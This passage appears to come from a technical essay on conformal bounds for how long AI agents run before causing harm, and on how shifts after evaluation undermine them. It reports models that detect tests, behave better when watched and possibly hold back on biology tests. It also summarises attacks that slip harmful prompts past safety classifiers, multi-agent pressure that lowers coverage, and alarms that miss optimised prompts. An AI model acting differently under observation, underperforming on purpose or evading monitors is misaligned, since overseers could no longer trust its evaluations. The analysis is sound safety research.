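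In evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) showed that it suspected a test about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to this suspicion, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Even then, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

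OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra also held back on some biology tests because it detected that it was being tested.

A perfect test score is hard to interpret if the model was thinking about the test. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers planted a forbidden shortcut in the evaluation software, and GPT-6 Astra never tried to use it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in at least half of the cases, the model had reasoned about how it would be graded.

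A model that is aware of being tested can also behave worse in tests than in deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about grading and that respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so such tests are useful for ranking models. But a bound on the time until harm depends on the actual rate of harm, which the tests can overestimate or underestimate.

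An evaluator could calibrate using only episodes where the agent shows no sign of recognising a test. In the example, this gives the correct rate of 17% if recognition is unrelated to how risky the task is. But an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tasks that look most staged may also offer the most opportunities for harm.

### Users who adapt

Users change their behaviour as they get to know an agent. A user may rephrase a request the agent has refused, and someone who has watched a hundred safe episodes may start approving commands without reading them. The covariates don't capture these later reactions.

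There seem to be no measurements of how much this shortens harm times in ordinary use, but attack experiments show what determined users can achieve. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a defence that compares the scores of two safety classifiers and treats disagreement as a warning. An attacker who knew about the defence and had full access to both models got harmful prompts past both classifiers in 11 of 20 cases.

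### Agents that follow other agents

An evaluator may test an agent alone and then deploy it among other agents whose messages it reads. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how this change can affect a conformal guarantee. They used multiple-choice questions and prediction sets of possible answers, so applying their results to harm times requires a further argument.

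The main experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of questions. Hu and Su calibrated the prediction sets on answers the models gave alone, with a target coverage of 90%. They then showed the models the same questions along with an invented conversation in which other agents answered them. When all of those agents gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%. When they disagreed or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to between 93% and 95%. In a larger experiment with six models and seven types of task, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to 69.8%.

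An attacker can also concentrate the damage where a monitor is unlikely to detect it. Hu and Su combined the four models into a single predictor and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. The attack did not require knowing the correct answers. It reduced coverage on those questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Reweighting could help only if the conversation were treated as a covariate, which would require estimating the mix of conversations in deployment. The attacker chooses the conversation and can change it at any time, so there is no fixed mix to estimate.

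Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Under a rule that lets the system act alone only when the set contains a single answer, it acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. For harm times, one would similarly calibrate on episodes in which other agents mislead the agent, for example by telling it that a deletion has been approved. The bound would then be valid under that kind of pressure but probably much lower.

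### How far coverage can fall

Some guarantee still holds if the evaluator can put an upper limit on how much deployment differs from evaluation. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance d, here between the joint distributions of covariates and harm time in the two settings. As with a change of mix, coverage falls by at most d. If no lower bound exceeds the cutoff c₀, differences in harm times beyond c₀ don't count towards d.

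*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for calibration data from changing conditions. The evaluator gives each calibration episode a fixed weight, which can be higher for episodes from recent versions of the agent. If the episodes are independent, coverage falls by at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between each calibration episode's distribution and the new episode's.

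The limit is slightly better when the change affects only some episodes. If 5% of deployment episodes are of an unseen kind and the rest are unchanged, as in the earlier case of a new task type, a bound calibrated for 90% coverage has at least 85.5% coverage. To keep 90% overall, the evaluator has to calibrate at a miss rate of about 5.3%.

Another approach assumes that no outcome becomes more than Γ times as likely in deployment. The miss rate is then at most Γα, so calibrating at α/Γ keeps it to at most α. The assumption only needs to hold for harm before the bound. For example, it holds there if the update multiplies the hazard at each step by at most Γ for every value of the covariates.

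Hu and Su's experiment shows that Γ is easy to underestimate. Unanimous wrong answers raised the miss rate from 10% to about 26%, a factor of 2.6. Someone who assumed Γ = 2 and calibrated at 5% would still have fallen short of the 90% target, because the miss rate at that setting was nearly 14%.

Cauchois and colleagues (2024) developed a method that requires coverage under every distribution within a chosen divergence of the calibration data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe it as part of their work on safe route planning. For the chi-squared divergence, the calculation is short. If the miss rate in evaluation is p and the divergence is at most ρ, the miss rate in deployment is at most

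p + √(ρ × p × (1 − p)).

The evaluator calibrates at the largest p for which this is at most α, with an allowance for sampling error. For ρ = 0.3 and α = 10%, p is about 2.1%.

The table applies these limits, without that allowance, to the 500 long-budget episodes of the deletion example. The target is 90% coverage in deployment, the model predicts the same step for every task, and harms are evenly spread within each hundred steps.

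| Assumed limit on the change | Miss rate for calibration | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 200 steps |
| At most 5% of episodes are of an unseen kind | 5.3% | about 144 steps |
| Total variation distance of at most 5% | 5% | about 140 steps |
| Early harm at most twice as likely | 5% | about 140 steps |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 0.3 | 2.1% | about 67 steps |
| Early harm at most five times as likely | 2% | about 67 steps |
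| Total variation distance of 10% or more | 0% | 0 steps |

These methods give conservative bounds because they guard against every possible shift of a given size. When the share of privileged tasks rose from 20% to 50% in the earlier example, the chi-squared divergence between the two mixes was 0.56. An evaluator who knew only this divergence would have to calibrate at a miss rate of about 1.3%, even though the harm rate before step 200 rose only from 8% to 14%.

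An evaluator who knows something about how harm times will change can make a smaller correction. Rahaman and colleagues also describe a method that separates small changes in every case from arbitrary changes in a few. For agents, suppose harm comes at most 30 steps earlier than before in 97% of episodes, and anything can happen in the other 3%. The evaluator then calibrates at 7%, which gives a bound of about 180 steps, and subtracts 30 to get 150.

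### Who could justify the limit

The calibration data can't supply d or Γ, because they contain no episodes from the changed agent. Earlier updates are only weak evidence about a new model. In the supply-chain test, the rate of completed attacks was 4.6 times as high for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 had completed no attacks in a smaller set of runs, so nobody could have derived a finite Γ for the next model from those runs alone.

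A developer with a long history of updates could treat each update as a single case. Suppose the developer knows the factor by which the harm rate grew after each of 19 past updates. If the next update is exchangeable with them, the probability that its factor exceeds all 19 is at most 5%. But developers change their training methods between models, which makes exchangeability hard to defend, and estimating each factor reliably requires enough recorded harms.

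Testing the new model is more convincing, but it mostly removes the need for Γ. An evaluator who has run the new agent often enough to put an upper limit on how much early harm has increased can use the same episodes to calibrate a new bound. Such tests also can't establish how an agent behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

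An operator can justify a limit by controlling the size of the change. If a new version handles a random 5% of episodes and the old version handles the rest, at most 5% of episodes are of a kind not seen in evaluation. Coverage over all episodes is then at least 85.5%, however dangerous the new version is, provided that the old version still behaves as it did in evaluation and the new version can't affect the old version's episodes. This guarantee doesn't apply to the 5% taken separately, so those episodes still need supervision.

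### Adjusting the bound after each episode

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require a limit on the change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate used for calibration according to what happens in deployment. After episode t, the rule is

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if harm came before the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.009, which makes the next bounds more conservative. Each episode without a miss raises α(t) by 0.001, so nine of them offset one miss.

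The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. Over N episodes, α(t) changes by a total of γ × (Nα − number of misses). It can't fall below −γ, because once it reaches zero the bound is zero steps and can't fail. The share of misses therefore exceeds α by at most

(α(1) + γ)/(γN).

If α(1) = 0.1, this is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 episodes. The argument requires no assumptions about the agent, the tasks or the users, so it holds even if users are trying to cause harm.

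However, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time, so misses can cluster. After 900 episodes without a miss, α(t) would have risen from 0.1 to 1, and the method would report the highest possible bound for every task. The agent could then cause harm before the bound in each of the next 100 episodes, and the guarantee would still hold. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods for their route planner because an average over time doesn't ensure safety at each moment.

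An operator can prevent this build-up by capping α(t) at α, which preserves the limit on excess misses. Even then, if an update made the agent cause harm at the first step of every episode, the bound would reach zero only after 12 harms. That may be acceptable for small mistakes but not for deleted customer databases. With a target of 99.9% and the same γ, a single miss sets the bound to zero for about the next 900 episodes, but the method still can't respond until that first miss occurs.

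Adaptive calibration works best when the operator learns the outcome at once. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses conformal bounds to keep agents within a spending limit and reports that an adaptive version restored coverage after a shift. The cost of an action is known as soon as it finishes, but harm can take much longer to discover. Anthropic discovered a false police tip after 72 days, by which time an operator running 1,000 episodes a day would have completed 72,000 more before the calibration could respond.

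If an overseer stops an episode before its bound, nobody knows whether err(t) should be 0 or 1. Recording 0 would raise the bounds when the overseer is preventing many harms. Recording 1 is safe, but frequent false alarms would then push the bounds towards zero.

### Alarms for a change in behaviour

An operator can also watch for signs of change and return to full supervision if any appear. Leong tested such an alarm on four safety classifiers, which score how unsafe each prompt looks. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, which were mostly harmful. The shifted prompts included rephrased requests, public jailbreaks and prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier.

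The alarm compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores. It went off when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeded a threshold set on harmless streams. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the shift began and did not go off on a matching stream with no shift. The other runs had false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

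These figures are for an abrupt and complete change. In simulations where only some of the new prompts were shifted, at least 20% had to be shifted for the alarm to detect the change in 80% of runs. A method that adds up small deviations over time could detect the change when 4% were shifted, but only after about 930 prompts. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic included a broader mix of chat, code and creative writing.

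After the alarm, recalibration worked poorly. The shift to rephrased harmful prompts had reduced the coverage of the classifiers' prediction sets by more than 50 percentage points. Reweighting the calibration prompts raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% for one classifier, but by at most 1.5 points for the other three. It helped those three so little because the model used to estimate the density ratios separated old prompts from new ones perfectly and therefore gave every calibration prompt the same minimum weight.

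On public jailbreak prompts, compressing the prompts' internal representations to 32 numbers raised coverage for Llama Guard, one of the classifiers, from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the correct answers changed along with the mix of prompts, and density ratios can't correct for a change in the answers.

An alarm's usefulness depends on whether something observable changes before harm occurs. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful episodes from 0.8% to 1.6%. An operator who counts only harms needs about 1,000 episodes to see the increase clearly, and by then about 16 harms have occurred. If permissions block nine out of ten harmful attempts, the share of episodes with an attempt rises from 8% to 16%. An operator who counts attempts can see this increase after about 100 episodes, when only one or two harms have occurred.

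Whether an alarm detects a change also depends on its reference data. If the agent behaves differently from its first day in deployment because it no longer suspects a test, an alarm that takes its baseline from that day will not go off. The operator has to compare deployment data with the evaluation records instead, and the two may differ for many harmless reasons.

Some changes give no warning. In Leong's tests, prompts optimised to fool one classifier scored much like harmless prompts, and that classifier's alarm missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. An alarm would likewise miss an agent whose steps look normal until it deletes the database.
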